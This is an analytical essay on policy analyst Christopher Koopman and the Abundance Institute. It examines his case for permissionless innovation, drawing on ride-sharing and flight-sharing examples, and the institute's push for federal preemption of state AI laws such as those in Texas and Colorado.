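# Christopher Koopman on permissionless innovation and federal preemption of state AI laws

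## Koopman, the Abundance Institute and the dispute over who regulates AI

Christopher Koopman is an American policy analyst who founded and runs the Abundance Institute, a Utah nonprofit that argues for light regulation of new technologies. He supports permissionless innovation, the view that people should be free to build and release artificial intelligence (AI) without first asking a government for approval, and that the law should deal with harms once they appear. He therefore opposes two policies that many American politicians want. One is state-by-state AI regulation, which critics call a patchwork. The other is a halt to AI or the data centers that run it, such as the data center pause in a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026. Koopman and Frazier argue in *The problem with pausing data centers* that such a pause is a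 pause on AI itself. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that the choice between state regulation, federal regulation or a mix of the two had become a practical question for policymakers by 2025. Koopman's views matter because that question remains unsettled and his institute presents its answer directly to members of Congress and state legislators.

### From Washington to Utah

Koopman trained in law and then in law and economics, a field that judges legal rules by how they change what people and firms do. In Washington he became a senior research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, and directed its technology policy program, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's staff profile, *Christopher Koopman*. He also taught at the university's law school. This background partly explains how he argues. Scholars of law and economics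 ask what is lost under a rule and who gains from it, and they count products that never reach the market among the losses.

In 2018 Koopman moved to Utah. He helped to set up Utah State University's Center for Growth and Opportunity and served as its executive director. He says in the University of Utah's *Abundance Institute brings optimistic view to U partnership* that he left because, after years of studying the obstacles that new technologies face, he was impatient to remove some of them. His model was the World Wide Web of the early 1990s, which grew with few rules specific to it, and he thought policymakers could do more to recreate those conditions.

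The Abundance Institute was founded in 2024. In March of that year, Neil Chilson, its head of AI policy, sent a federal agency a comment on AI models whose parameters anyone can download. He later cited the comment in the endnotes to his testimony before the U.S. House of Representatives.

In 2021 Governor Spencer Cox appointed Koopman to a four-year term on Utah's Personal Privacy Oversight Commission, and a speaker biography, TEDAI's *Christopher Koopman*, lists him as the commission's chairman. The commission reviews how government bodies in the state handle personal data, so his seat does not show that he favors closer supervision of technology companies. It is at least as consistent with a wariness of official power.

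### What the institute does

The Abundance Institute's stated purpose is to remove cultural and political obstacles to new technologies. A 2024 copy of its website opens with the claim that fear is depriving people of their future, and lists four tasks: to develop talent, to support a community of founders and optimists, to shape policy before a technology goes mainstream, and to turn public feeling from pessimism to optimism. The third task explains much of how the staff spend their time. They think the public debate about AI would have gone better if someone had started it ten years sooner, and they want to start earlier on the next technology.

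To show that fear misleads, the University of Utah's profile cites old beliefs that cycling caused appendicitis, that radio softened the brain and that crossword puzzles were a harmful waste of time. These examples were chosen because the fears proved wrong. Such a list would leave out asbestos and leaded gasoline, since the people who worried about those were right. The examples show that some fears of new things are foolish, which few opponents would deny, but they don't help readers tell foolish fears from justified ones.

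The institute's website listed 11 staff and 12 outside fellows in 2024, most of the fellows academics or writers, and a year later the university counted a team of 12. The institute began with two subjects, AI and energy, and treats them as one problem because AI uses so much electricity. Koopman says permitting, the government approvals needed before construction, takes five to 15 years for a new energy plant. He argues that AI will grow faster than plants can be approved, so approvals rather than engineering will limit its growth.

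In March 2025 the institute announced a partnership with the University of Utah. The institute brings its knowledge of policy, and the university brings credibility, researchers who have run into regulatory obstacles, and chances to publicize fields in which it might lead. The university's president, Taylor Randall, told Deseret News that the arrangement would bring inventors, regulators, legislators and investors along together. The institute stays independent, and neither the university's account nor the newspaper's mentions any payment between the two.

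### Who pays for it

Public records show how much money the institute receives but not where it comes from. Civic Intelligence's *Utah Nonprofit Organizations*, a directory of nonprofits and their tax filings, lists one filing for the institute, for 2024, with revenue of $7,096,663 and assets of $1,532,853. That is a lot of money for a dozen people in what seems to be their first year. The institute takes small tax-deductible gifts through an *Abundance Institute* page on a donation website, but larger donors probably supplied most of the money. American law lets a public charity keep its donors' names out of the public copy of its tax return, and the directory gives none.

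Critics suspect that the Koch network, the foundations and advocacy groups around the industrialist Charles Koch, backs the institute. The watchdog database LittleSis labels it "Koch-backed" in the entry *Neil Chilson*. In an article on the money behind the wider "abundance" movement, the progressive news site Common Dreams wrote that the institute was closely related to the Center for Growth and Opportunity and that almost all of the institute's staff had come from there.

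The institute is linked to the Koch network through its people. Koopman ran the Center, and both Chilson and the institute's energy lead, Josh Smith, worked there. Chilson had earlier worked for Stand Together, one of the main organizations in the network. A financial link is harder to establish. The Charles Koch Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* (2024) lists $500,000 for the Center and $2.5 million for Utah State University, but no grant to the Abundance Institute. This is only weak evidence against the critics, because the return covers only that foundation's grants and the network has other grantmakers, including Stand Together Trust. The records show that Koch money supported the Center, which most of the institute's founders came from. Nobody has documented a Koch grant to the institute itself, and the records show no money from any AI company.

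Koopman's answer to whom he works for is "We advocate for the businesses, industries, and innovators that don't exist yet." That may well be his sincere motive, but it does not help much with the question of influence, because any corporate donations must come from existing companies, which also gain from lighter rules.

### Who speaks for it

Readers looking for Koopman's views on a particular AI bill will mostly find Chilson's. Chilson is a lawyer, computer scientist and former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency. *About Neil* (2025), a witness biography from the U.S. House of Representatives, traces his career from the commission through Stand Together and the Center to the institute. Aspen Digital's *Neil Chilson* lists him as a founding member of the institute.

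Chilson has testified to Congress for the institute at least three times. On April 1, 2025, he asked a House oversight subcommittee to protect AI firms from conflicting state rules and to speed up permitting for energy projects (full record in House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *America's AI Moonshot*, 2025). He also asked for federal regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator relaxes some rules while a firm tries out a product under supervision. His example came from Utah, whose first sandbox agreement was with ElizaChat, the maker of a mental wellness app for teenagers. His testimony to a House antitrust subcommittee the next day, *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape* (2025), gave a favorable account of competition among AI companies. On June 30, 2026, he spoke at a House Energy and Commerce hearing on American competitiveness, where his material covered European technology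 rules, open-source AI and robotics. He also writes for the press. His *Four pages that could reshape American AI policy* (2026) welcomed a White House framework for a national AI law and urged Congress to turn it into a statute.

Josh Smith leads the work on energy and, according to IEEE PES's *Josh T. Smith*, previously ran research programs at the Center. In March 2025 he and Chilson wrote the comment on AI policy that the Abundance Institute (2025) sent to the federal government. It cites a newspaper article by Koopman on AI regulation in Texas, but Chilson and Smith note that the views in the comment are their own.

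Koopman writes shorter pieces. He wrote the Texas article alone, for the Houston Chronicle in January 2025, but he more often writes with a co-author. Posts on the Abundance Institute's LinkedIn page point to an article on small nuclear reactors with Eli Dourado, the institute's chief economist, and to one with Smith that proposes zones on federal land where energy projects could be built quickly. Kevin Frazier, his co-author on the data center pause, is a senior fellow at the institute, according to the author's note to another Frazier article, *States shouldn't reap AI benefits without bearing costs*. Koopman also gives interviews. In a podcast on Podbean about data centers and the electric grid, he blames slow permitting and outdated rules for the strain.

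Koopman does not appear to have testified on AI, either in Congress or in a state legislature. His congressional testimony on record dates from 2018 and concerns other technologies, and a search for later testimony on AI found only his colleagues'. He may still have testified in a state, because state committees keep uneven records and the University of Utah describes the institute's staff as regulars at state capitols. Chilson's testimony is good evidence of the institute's position, but it is good evidence of Koopman's only where he has made the same point under his own name, which he often has not done on the finer details of AI law.

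### The legal terms

Much of the dispute is about when a rule should apply. An ex ante rule applies before a product reaches the public, as when a restaurant has to pass a health inspection before it can open. An ex post rule applies after something has gone wrong, as when a diner with food poisoning sues the restaurant. Most businesses are subject to both. Permissionless innovation relies heavily on ex post rules, and it is most persuasive where a court can trace the harm to someone and money can compensate for it. The opposing view, the precautionary principle, is that a new technology should be held back until its makers show that it is acceptably safe.

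It also matters whether a rule binds the developer, which builds an AI model, or the deployer, which puts the model to a particular use. If a software company trains a language model and a bank uses it to sort loan applications, the software company is the developer and the bank is the deployer. A legislature has to decide whether one or both should be held responsible when the bank turns away a qualified applicant. One company can be both, as when the maker of a model also sells a chatbot that runs on it.

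The institute showed where it stands on both points in a November 2025 presentation to a committee of the Montana legislature. The presentation's contact address seems to belong to Taylor Barkley, whom the 2024 website lists as director of public policy. The slides, the Abundance Institute's *AI* (2025), sort laws into those to copy and those to avoid. The laws to avoid include California's SB 53, which places duties on developers of the most advanced models, and New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers to obtain a bias audit before using automated hiring tools. They also include Nevada's and Illinois's bans on AI therapy. The laws to copy include Utah's rules on AI therapy and proposed measures against sexual deepfakes.

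This list only partly fits the slogan "regulate uses, not models", which people often use to describe the institute's position. Hiring and therapy are both uses of AI, and the institute seems to dislike the laws covering them because they require an audit first or ban the use outright. The list also shows that the institute will recommend state AI laws when it likes their content, even though it complains about a patchwork of state laws.

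The last term is federal preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause and applies when a state law conflicts with a federal one or when Congress intends to be the only regulator of a field, according to the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*. Congress can also preempt state law explicitly in a statute. For example, federal law sets the format of the nutrition panel on a box of cereal and bars states from requiring a different one, so the same box can be sold in all fifty. Congress could override state laws and put a strict federal law, a mild one or none at all in their place, and much of the suspicion of preemption proposals comes from the third possibility.

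States moved first on AI because no general federal law blocked their laws or made them unnecessary. They considered nearly 1,100 AI bills in 2025 alone, according to Future Caucus' *Lawmakers face mounting tech opposition over AI rules*. Congress has not passed a general law because its members disagree about what protections should replace the state laws it would override. That disagreement helped defeat a proposed moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill (Center for American Progress, 2025).

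## Permissionless innovation, from ride-sharing to AI

Koopman's position on AI applies a general view of new products that he developed in the 2010s, mostly by studying taxis and small airplanes. Adam Thierer, then his colleague at the Mercatus Center, stated that view most fully in *Permissionless Innovation* (2016). Thierer argues that people should be free to experiment with an invention unless someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm to society. The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever wants to stop a product, not on its inventor.

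Thierer and Koopman both take the early internet as their model. Commercial use of the network was illegal until the early 1990s, and Thierer quotes a 1982 MIT handbook that warned students not to send email for profit. Once the government opened the network to business, nobody needed a regulator's approval to start a search engine or an online store. Koopman (2018), in *Koopman Testifies Before Joint Economic Committee*, credited this freedom with much of the economic growth the internet brought, and said the country had dealt with harms after they occurred.

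Koopman and Thierer both accept some legal limits on innovation. In his 2015 Cato Unbound essay, *Today's Solutions, Tomorrow's Problems*, Koopman wrote that existing laws on liability, theft and fraud already cover many of the harms that new rules target, and that lawmakers should apply those laws first. If those laws prove unworkable, he would add simple legal principles rather than detailed rules for each technology. Thierer says his view is "not an absolutist position" and accepts that governments should restrict uranium and bazookas.

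However, the internet is an awkward model for an approach that relies on the courts. Thierer thinks today's internet would probably not exist without Section 230, a 1996 provision that shields online platforms from much of the liability for what their users post. Internet companies avoided an important part of the law that applies after harm occurs, as well as the need for advance approval, so their success is weak evidence of how well lawsuits correct the harms of a new technology.

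Koopman makes four claims in support of permissionless innovation as the default. Rules about who may enter a market tend to protect the firms already in it. Technology can now solve many of the problems that once justified those rules. Regulators cannot foresee the products their rules will cover. And if one country turns innovators away, they will go to another.

### Rules that keep rivals out

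Economists call it regulatory capture when regulation comes to serve the firms it governs. In *The Sharing Economy and Consumer Protection Regulation*, Koopman, Mitchell and Thierer (2014) explain why this is common. A rule that limits competition is worth a lot to a few companies and costs each customer only a little, so the companies have more reason to organize and lobby. Regulators also depend on companies for technical knowledge, and people move back and forth between the agencies and the industry. Taxis are the paper's main example. New York City had 12,799 licensed taxis in 2006, compared with 21,000 in 1931, when it had about a million fewer people.

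Koopman feared that the new ride-sharing laws would protect Uber from competition, as the old laws had protected taxi owners. In the Cato essay he pointed to a Virginia bill that would charge each ride-sharing company $100,000 initially and $60,000 a year after that, or $340,000 over five years. *Level the Playing Field*, Feeney's lead essay in the same symposium, gave Uber's valuation at the time as $40 billion. The five-year total would have been less than a thousandth of one percent of that valuation, but about a third of the money available to a startup with $1 million in funding. Virginia's limousine companies made the same complaint, according to the trade magazine Chauffeur Driven.

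Koopman was largely right about the fees. *Transportation Network Companies* (2016), a report to Virginia's legislature, found that they were far higher than in most states and "may be creating a barrier to entry". The legislature then gave companies a second option, a $20 surcharge for each driver record they buy, which the governor approved in February 2017 (Plural Policy, *HB 2032* (2017)). Under this option, a startup that checks 200 drivers pays $4,000. The choice was still in the Code of Virginia's *Filing and application fees* in July 2025. But the state found and corrected its own mistake about two years after passing the law, which one would not expect if captured rules were as hard to remove as Koopman suggests.

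The law replaced a ban on ride-sharing that Virginia had imposed in 2014, and the state had fined Uber $26,000 and Lyft $9,000 (WYDaily, 2015). In *Transportation Network Companies in Virginia* (2014), the Virginia Department of Motor Vehicles had asked whether existing law would give passengers a safe and reliable service. Another 2015 bill, *VA HB1981* (LegiScan, 2015), set fees starting at $70,000 and tied them to the cost of running the program. The state had reasons to charge a fee, and even an expensive license allowed more competition than a ban.

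In Feeney's symposium, Dean Baker, a left-leaning economist, agreed with Koopman that taxi companies had used regulation to limit competition, and he credited Uber with breaking their hold. But he thought many taxi rules served a real purpose, such as those on brake inspections, criminal background checks, insurance and service for disabled passengers. He argued that exempting Uber from them amounted to a subsidy, and he wanted one modernized set of rules for everyone. Koopman and his co-authors also want equal treatment, but they would reach it by "deregulating down", which means loosening the rules on taxis. The theory of capture doesn't show which of them is right, because the same rule can protect taxi owners from competition and keep cars with bad brakes off the road.

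Another objection is that regulation is not the main thing holding small companies back. Senator Martin Heinrich, the senior Democrat at the 2018 hearing, blamed a shortage of capital and bad tax policy (transcript in the Joint Economic Committee's *Breaking Through the Regulatory Barrier*, 2018). Jessica Milano, a former Treasury official, testified that many small-business owners worry more about access to capital than about regulation, and that 82 percent said they could live with fair and manageable rules. The poll came from an advocacy group on whose board she sat. Neither raised this objection with Koopman. He could have answered that a flat fee does the most damage to companies that struggle to raise money.

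Representative Carolyn Maloney asked the witnesses whether a law against abusive credit card practices was unnecessary red tape. Koopman said he was no expert on financial markets and seemed about to answer no when she moved on. She then asked about a White House budget office report on the costs and benefits of federal rules, which he had not read. Milano had, and said it estimated the benefits at $287 billion or more and the costs at $115 billion or less. Those figures are good evidence against the view that regulation is wasteful on the whole. They are not much evidence about taxi licenses, which are local, and a favorable total can include many bad rules.

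### Ratings in place of inspectors

Many consumer protection rules exist because sellers know more than buyers. The economist George Akerlof described the danger in a 1970 paper on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars. Suppose half the used cars in a town are worth $10,000 and the other half, the lemons, are worth $4,000. Only the sellers know which is which, so a careful buyer will offer about $7,000, the average. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, and soon only lemons remain on the market. Good cars go unsold even though some people would have paid full value for them.

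Governments have often responded with licenses and inspections. Koopman and colleagues argue that the internet largely solves the problem without them. Passengers rate drivers, so a bad driver can no longer pass for a good one. Uber and Lyft also let riders follow the route by GPS and hold every customer's card details, which protects drivers from theft. Koopman and colleagues add that companies cannot capture such tools the way they capture regulators. This claim is too strong, because the platform owns the rating system and decides what it shows.

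Ratings work best for things a customer can see. A passenger knows whether the driver was rude, but not whether the brakes are worn or whether the insurance will pay after a crash. Baker's example was a traveler who takes a cab from an airport at two in the morning and doesn't want to research its safety record. The paper cites a poll in which 93 percent of economists agreed that competition from Uber and Lyft makes consumers better off. But the statement they agreed with assumed equal "safety and insurance requirements" for ride-sharing companies and taxis, so it supports Baker at least as well as it supports Koopman.

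Koopman conceded something similar at the 2018 hearing, after saying that people learn more about restaurants from the review site Yelp than from city health inspectors. Representative Don Beyer replied that diners use Yelp because they assume an inspector has already checked the kitchen, and told him, "You need both." Koopman said, "Oh, certainly," and mentioned a report that New York's inspectors were using Yelp reviews to decide which restaurants to visit. His answer was sensible, but in his example the reviews help inspectors rather than replace them.

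Customer ratings also leave out everyone who is not a customer. Baker noted that more cars mean more congestion and pollution for other people, and he thought a fee or some limit on their number was reasonable. Avi Asher-Schapiro, a journalist in the same symposium, wrote about the drivers. He interviewed a former Marine in Los Angeles who made $1,200 a week when he started driving for Uber in May 2014. The man quit the following January, after his pay fell to $400.

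Koopman replied that such problems are usually the failings of particular companies, that each one is a chance for a rival to do better, and that anecdotes can mislead. He was right to be wary of a single driver's story. But in this story, Uber had cut its fares to beat its rivals Lyft and Sidecar, so competition lowered the driver's pay. A company can win customers by fixing what bothers them, but it has much less reason to fix drivers' problems as long as enough people are willing to drive.

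### Products that no rule foresaw

Koopman objected to more than the cost of the ride-sharing laws. He noticed that states had based their new legal category, the "transportation network company", on the assumptions that the company does not own the car and that a person drives it. Driverless cars would break both assumptions. Since states usually treated any ride service outside their categories as illegal, the makers of driverless cars would have to wait for a new law before they could carry passengers.

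The flight-sharing company Flytenow became his favorite example. American private pilots may split the cost of a flight with their passengers but may not make a profit. For decades they had found passengers through notices on airport corkboards. Flytenow moved these notices to an app and had 25,000 users within two years. In 2014 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided that Flytenow's pilots were common carriers, meaning businesses that offer transport to the public, and needed commercial certificates. A federal appeals court upheld the decision, and in January 2017 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

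Koopman's 2017 paper on the case, which the Joint Economic Committee printed with his testimony, explains how the company lost. A 1986 FAA circular defines a common carrier as one that holds itself out as willing to carry people or goods from place to place for compensation. Flytenow tried to stay outside this definition. Only members could see the flights, pilots chose the route and time and could refuse anyone, and passengers paid no more than their share of the costs. The FAA ruled that a share of the costs was still compensation and that the other precautions were not enough. Koopman wanted Congress to write into law a narrower definition that would let pilots and passengers agree to fly on other terms.

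He blames the outcome on old guidance that didn't account for the internet. That may be only part of the explanation. The FAA let pilots post flights on Facebook, which makes its line between legal and illegal notices hard to follow. But it may also have understood the app quite well. Few people outside an airfield ever read its corkboard, whereas an app can introduce thousands of strangers to pilots, which is much closer to offering transport to the public.

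On safety, Koopman argued that cheaper flying would keep private pilots in practice, and noted that European flight-sharing had had more than 1,000 bookings and no reported accidents. That is too few flights to show much, because even if one flight in 400 ended in an accident, there would be about an 8 percent chance of seeing none in 1,000. He also argued that adults can judge the risk for themselves, and that a ban takes away some of their liberty even if it makes them a little safer. People who share that value will find this argument persuasive whatever the accident figures are.

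A more general difficulty is that people who cannot foresee new products cannot foresee their harms either. A government cannot decide from uncertainty alone whether to allow or forbid a product while it waits to learn more, but uncertainty is a reason to choose rules that are easy to change, like Virginia's fees.

### Innovators who leave

Thierer uses the term innovation arbitrage for when innovators move to places whose rules suit them better. Koopman told Congress that this was already happening, and his main evidence was Wingly, a European flight-sharing company. While flight-sharing in the United States made no progress, Wingly had signed up 150,000 users and 10,000 pilots in France, Germany and the United Kingdom, and had just raised €2 million.

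Wingly shows that a product banned in one country can do well in another, but not that innovators move. Flytenow did not go to Europe; a different company served European customers under European rules. Koopman's better example at the hearing was Google's drone project, which developed most of its technology in the United States but did much of its early testing in Australia, where regulators were more willing to let drones fly over people. Even when companies do move, that is not always a reason to match the other country's rules, because the country with the weakest protections would then set the standard for everyone.

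The example is further complicated because Wingly grew after a regulator had adapted its rules. The European Aviation Safety Agency extended its existing cost-sharing rules to online platforms. It required everyone aboard, including the pilot, to share the direct costs, and allowed no more than six people to do so. It also worked with Wingly on safety, and the company published a checklist for pilots. Koopman described this approvingly, saying that the agency had helped set up practices to ensure that "the feared harm never comes to pass". He can fairly say that the European regulators began by presuming the flights should be allowed, while the Americans presumed they should not. But the European agency still set conditions to prevent accidents before any had happened, so the example makes a stronger case for quick and flexible regulators than for leaving harms to the courts.

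### Two test cases for AI

Whether any of this applies to AI depends on the kind of harm. Waiting for a harm to happen before acting makes sense only if the harm is traceable and small enough to compensate, people notice it, and someone can undo it or at least stop it from spreading. A bad taxi ride meets all four conditions. Some uses of AI meet most of them, and others meet none.

If an employer screens job applications with an AI tool that wrongly ranks older applicants lower, each of them loses a chance at a job. That is a real injury, but the employer can reconsider the applications, a court can award damages, and the developer can repair the tool. American law already forbids age discrimination in hiring, so Koopman's advice to apply existing law first works fairly well here.

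The hard part of correcting hiring tools after the fact is noticing the problem. A rejected applicant gets a form letter and doesn't know how the software ranked anyone else. Ratings won't help much, because the tool's customer is the employer and applicants can't review it. Someone has to compare the results for hundreds of people, which is possible only if the employer has kept records. After-the-fact correction can therefore work for hiring tools, but it probably needs a modest rule in advance about records or testing. The Abundance Institute opposes New York City's version of such a rule, as its Montana slides show. Whether states or Congress should write one is a separate dispute.

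Liability law would be nearly useless if an AI model gave a malicious person the missing instructions for making a contagious pathogen. Thousands or millions of people could die. Nobody might notice anything until the outbreak, and investigators might never learn that a model had helped. Damages could not undo the deaths, and the threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent because a company can lose no more than it owns. If the developer had released the model for anyone to download, it could not recall the copies.

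The best reply is that permissionless innovation already makes an exception for such cases. Thierer says precaution might be justified when a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. A defender can say that help with biological weapons belongs under this exception and that the government should write a narrow rule for it. The government might require developers to test the most capable models for this danger, or require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, and leave the rest of AI alone. This is a good reply because the danger of biological weapons doesn't justify licensing hiring software.

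Koopman has given the general part of this reply, but not about AI. When the chairman of the 2018 hearing asked him when regulation is necessary, he said that regulators should separate harm from fear and, where there is "clearly tangible, irreversible, catastrophic harm", write a narrow rule to prevent it. His examples were flight-sharing and drones. He did not say how a regulator would recognize such a harm in a technology that had not yet caused one. In 2026 he made a different argument about AI, that deployment has made it safer.

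The exception conflicts with Koopman's statement in the same answer that the most important thing an agency can do is act on actual harm rather than the fear of harm. Waiting for actual harm from an engineered pandemic would be too late, so regulators would have to act on a forecast. Someone would have to test models before their release, and requiring that would be an ex ante rule, even if a narrow one.

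Thierer's list is also stricter than Koopman's answer, because it generally rules out precaution against harms that are highly improbable or distant. An AI-assisted pandemic might be catastrophic and irreversible but unlikely in any given year, and the list includes no method for weighing these features against each other. If there were a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a million deaths, the average would be 1,000 deaths a year, enough to justify a good deal of precaution. Thierer recommends benefit-cost analysis for deciding when to regulate in advance, and a careful analysis would give this risk a lot of weight, even though its low probability counts against acting under his list.

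## The case against a patchwork of state AI laws and for federal preemption

On January 24, 2025, the Houston Chronicle published Koopman's article "Could Texas strangle its AI boom before it starts?" The article was about HB 1709, an AI bill that Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative, had filed just before Christmas. Chilson and Smith (2025) cite the article in *Comment on Request for Information* when they warn that Republican-led states were also considering AI laws like Colorado's.

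The bill covered AI systems that are a substantial factor in consequential decisions about people, such as whom to hire. Meyer (2025), in *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill*, reported that developers and deployers would have to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, including unintentional discrimination. Developers would also have to keep detailed records of their training data, and deployers would have to assess each system's impact every year and within 90 days of a substantial change. Fines could reach $200,000 per violation. Dean Ball, a researcher at the Mercatus Center, objected that companies change the most advanced models almost monthly, so users of those models would be writing assessments constantly.

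The legislature dropped most of these duties. On June 22, 2025, Governor Greg Abbott signed HB 149, a much narrower law that the law firm Goodwin (2025) judged more accommodating of innovation than the original bill. It bans a short list of deliberate misuses, such as deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. If an employer's screening tool accidentally ranked older applicants lower, the employer might have violated the first bill by failing to take reasonable care, but would not violate HB 149's ban on discrimination, which requires intent. Companies also get 60 days to fix a violation before the state can act against them. In *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, Ferraro and Saber (2025) expect the law to expose many companies to investigation, since the attorney general can demand documents after a single complaint, but few to punishment.

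Texas is mixed evidence for Koopman's side. It shows that Republican legislators also propose burdensome AI laws, but the Texas legislature scaled the bill back within six months without a federal law forcing it to. In November 2025, 16 Texas state senators, nine of them Republicans, asked the state's two U.S. senators to defend HB 149 against federal preemption, according to the Texas Tribune.

Koopman himself does not seem to have commented publicly on the 2025 moratorium or any later preemption proposal. His colleagues Chilson, Smith, Barkley and Frazier have made the institute's case. Critics of preemption seem to argue with the position or the technology industry rather than with Koopman by name.

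### The argument for a single rule

In January 2026, Chilson signed a letter to Congress on the institute's behalf, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026). Thierer also signed the letter, which came from more than 40 organizations. The signatories argue that AI systems operate across state lines, that state rules for them are inconsistent, and that large firms can absorb the cost of complying while startups cannot. They add that a few states may end up setting the rules for the whole country. They therefore want Congress to override certain state laws for a limited period while it writes a national framework.

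The claim about state lines is strong for developers. A company trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so a state that regulates the training affects people in the other 49. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) agree that the case for federal rules is strongest here. They think it is weaker for uses such as mortgage decisions and self-driving cars, which fall into areas states have long regulated.

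This distinction is awkward for the institute because Chilson and Smith want a "use-based approach" to regulation. States have traditionally regulated many of those uses, so accepting this approach leaves less for Congress to take over. They could reply that states would keep their ordinary laws against fraud and discrimination and lose only the laws that single out AI.

It is less clear that state duties conflict. Fu and Phillips-Robins looked at the laws states had passed rather than the much larger number of bills. In 2024, 41 states passed 107 laws on AI. Most were narrow, such as bans on AI-generated sexual images of children or rules for political advertising. Many of the rest created study groups or research programs. Only Colorado had put broad duties on developers.

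Colorado's 2024 law comes closest to what the institute fears. It covers AI used in important decisions about housing, jobs, health care and education, and requires developers to document their systems and take reasonable care against discrimination. Chilson and Smith call it a law "that no one knows how to implement." Governor Jared Polis, who signed it, also had reservations and called a special session in August 2025 to consider amendments. Legislators failed to agree on any, but delayed the law's start from February to June 30, 2026. By October 2026 the dispute had reached the courts, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an explainer by unnamed editors.

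Supporters of preemption can fairly say the risk of a patchwork has grown. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI. Some Democratic governors share the worry. O'Bagy, writing for the industry group TechNet, quotes Governor Ned Lamont of Connecticut on a "patchwork quilt of regulations." Fu and Phillips-Robins think preemption makes most sense after state laws have begun to conflict but before they become entrenched. By that test, the institute's early 2025 proposals came too soon but might be timely a few years later.

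### What a patchwork would cost

The cost of a patchwork depends on how much of the work done for one state a company can reuse in the next. Take an invented example. A startup spends *c* to comply with its first state's AI law, and a share *s* of that work also satisfies every other state. If *n* states have such laws, its total cost is

*c*(1 + (*n* − 1)(1 − *s*)).

If *c* is $100,000 and all 50 states pass laws, the startup pays $5 million when none of the work carries over and $590,000 when 90 percent does. If only three states pass laws and 90 percent of the work carries over, it pays $120,000. The formula does not work when two laws contradict each other, because no amount of spending would satisfy both. Chilson and Smith write of "conflicting" state laws but do not name two that contradict each other.

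A $590,000 bill that Google would hardly notice could ruin a startup. Virginia's flat fee for ride-sharing companies was also harder on small firms, and this uneven burden is why Chilson (2025) told Congress that overregulation is the biggest threat to competition in AI. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the Center for American Progress, concedes that small firms' worries about cost "may not be baseless." But Alvarez thinks large companies would gain at least as much from preemption, because they can afford to comply and would still prefer less scrutiny. The January 2026 letter gives this view some support, since the signatories who argued on behalf of startups included three technology trade associations. Legislatures can also protect small firms directly, as HB 1709 did by exempting small businesses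 from its extensive paperwork.

The complaint about cost also conflicts with the complaint that a few states will set the rules for everyone. A company may find it cheaper to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere than to run a different version of its product in each state. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that state laws are becoming national standards, and that the fear of a patchwork therefore "bears little resemblance to reality." If every company follows California's rules nationwide, *s* is close to 1 and preemption would eliminate little duplicated work. The remaining complaint is that California's legislators are making rules for people in Texas, who cannot vote them out. That is reasonable, but it has little to do with compliance costs, and its strength depends on whether California's rules are any good.

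Congress has overridden such a state before. In 2014, Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a much weaker federal law that replaced it. Fu and Phillips-Robins take this as a sign that Congress can wait, because it can act quickly once a state goes too far. In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) also opposes early and sweeping preemption, but he concedes that today's polarized Congress may find it harder to act so quickly.

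Even if every step of the argument held, it would show only that the country should have one rule, not that the rule should be light. When food companies asked Congress for a single labeling law around 1990, they got a strict one, which states could enforce but not change. A strict federal AI law would save a startup as much duplicated work as a mild one. The preference for a light rule comes from permissionless innovation, and someone who rejects that view could accept everything else in the letter and ask for a federal licensing agency.

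### Competition between the states

Preemption is hard to reconcile with innovation arbitrage, which Koopman described to Congress in 2018. If innovators can leave, a state with bad rules loses companies and has a reason to improve them. A single national rule would weaken that incentive and make it harder for states to learn from one another, as the institute encouraged Montana to do when it presented Utah's laws as models.

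Supporters of preemption can answer that arbitrage works only when a company can escape a law by moving. Google could test its drones in Australia, but HB 149 applies to anyone whose products Texans use, so a startup that moves from Austin to Salt Lake City must still obey it unless it also gives up its Texan customers. This answer applies to most software sold online, but it does not justify the one-sided preemption proposed in 2025. The moratorium would have blocked state laws that restrict AI and allowed those that "facilitate" it, so states could have competed only to be more permissive.

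Alvarez defends state laws as experiments that show Congress what works. Frazier replies in Lawfare that legislatures rarely run them as experiments. They don't state a hypothesis or collect data, and most laws have no expiry date, so they stay in force whether or not they work. That is probably true of many state AI laws, but adding expiry dates would solve this problem without taking the power away from the states.

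### The proposals of March 2025

In their comment for the administration's AI Action Plan, Chilson and Smith asked for several kinds of federal pressure on the states and for a law that would preempt restrictive state rules or ban certain kinds of them.

Under one proposal, federal agencies would explain which state AI laws would make a state ineligible for certain federal funds, including broadband grants. States could still legally regulate AI, but they could lose those funds. A poor rural state might give up its AI law to keep its broadband money, while California might not, so the pressure would be weakest on the states that worry the institute most.

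Another was to support lawsuits under the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have inferred that states may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. For laws that do not discriminate, the usual test is whether the burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighs the local benefit. *Adam Thierer Testimony* describes this test but urges Congress not to wait for the courts. Such cases take years, and a judge has to weigh an uncertain burden on business against an uncertain benefit to residents.

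Chilson and Smith also suggested three laws for Congress to pass:

- A safe harbor would list a few light practices. A developer of general-purpose models that followed them would be exempt from other state and federal requirements.
- A limit on liability would protect those developers when other people use their models to cause damage.
- A right to compute would allow a government to restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing power only where this was demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A state that wanted to license the training of large models would have to meet that standard in court.

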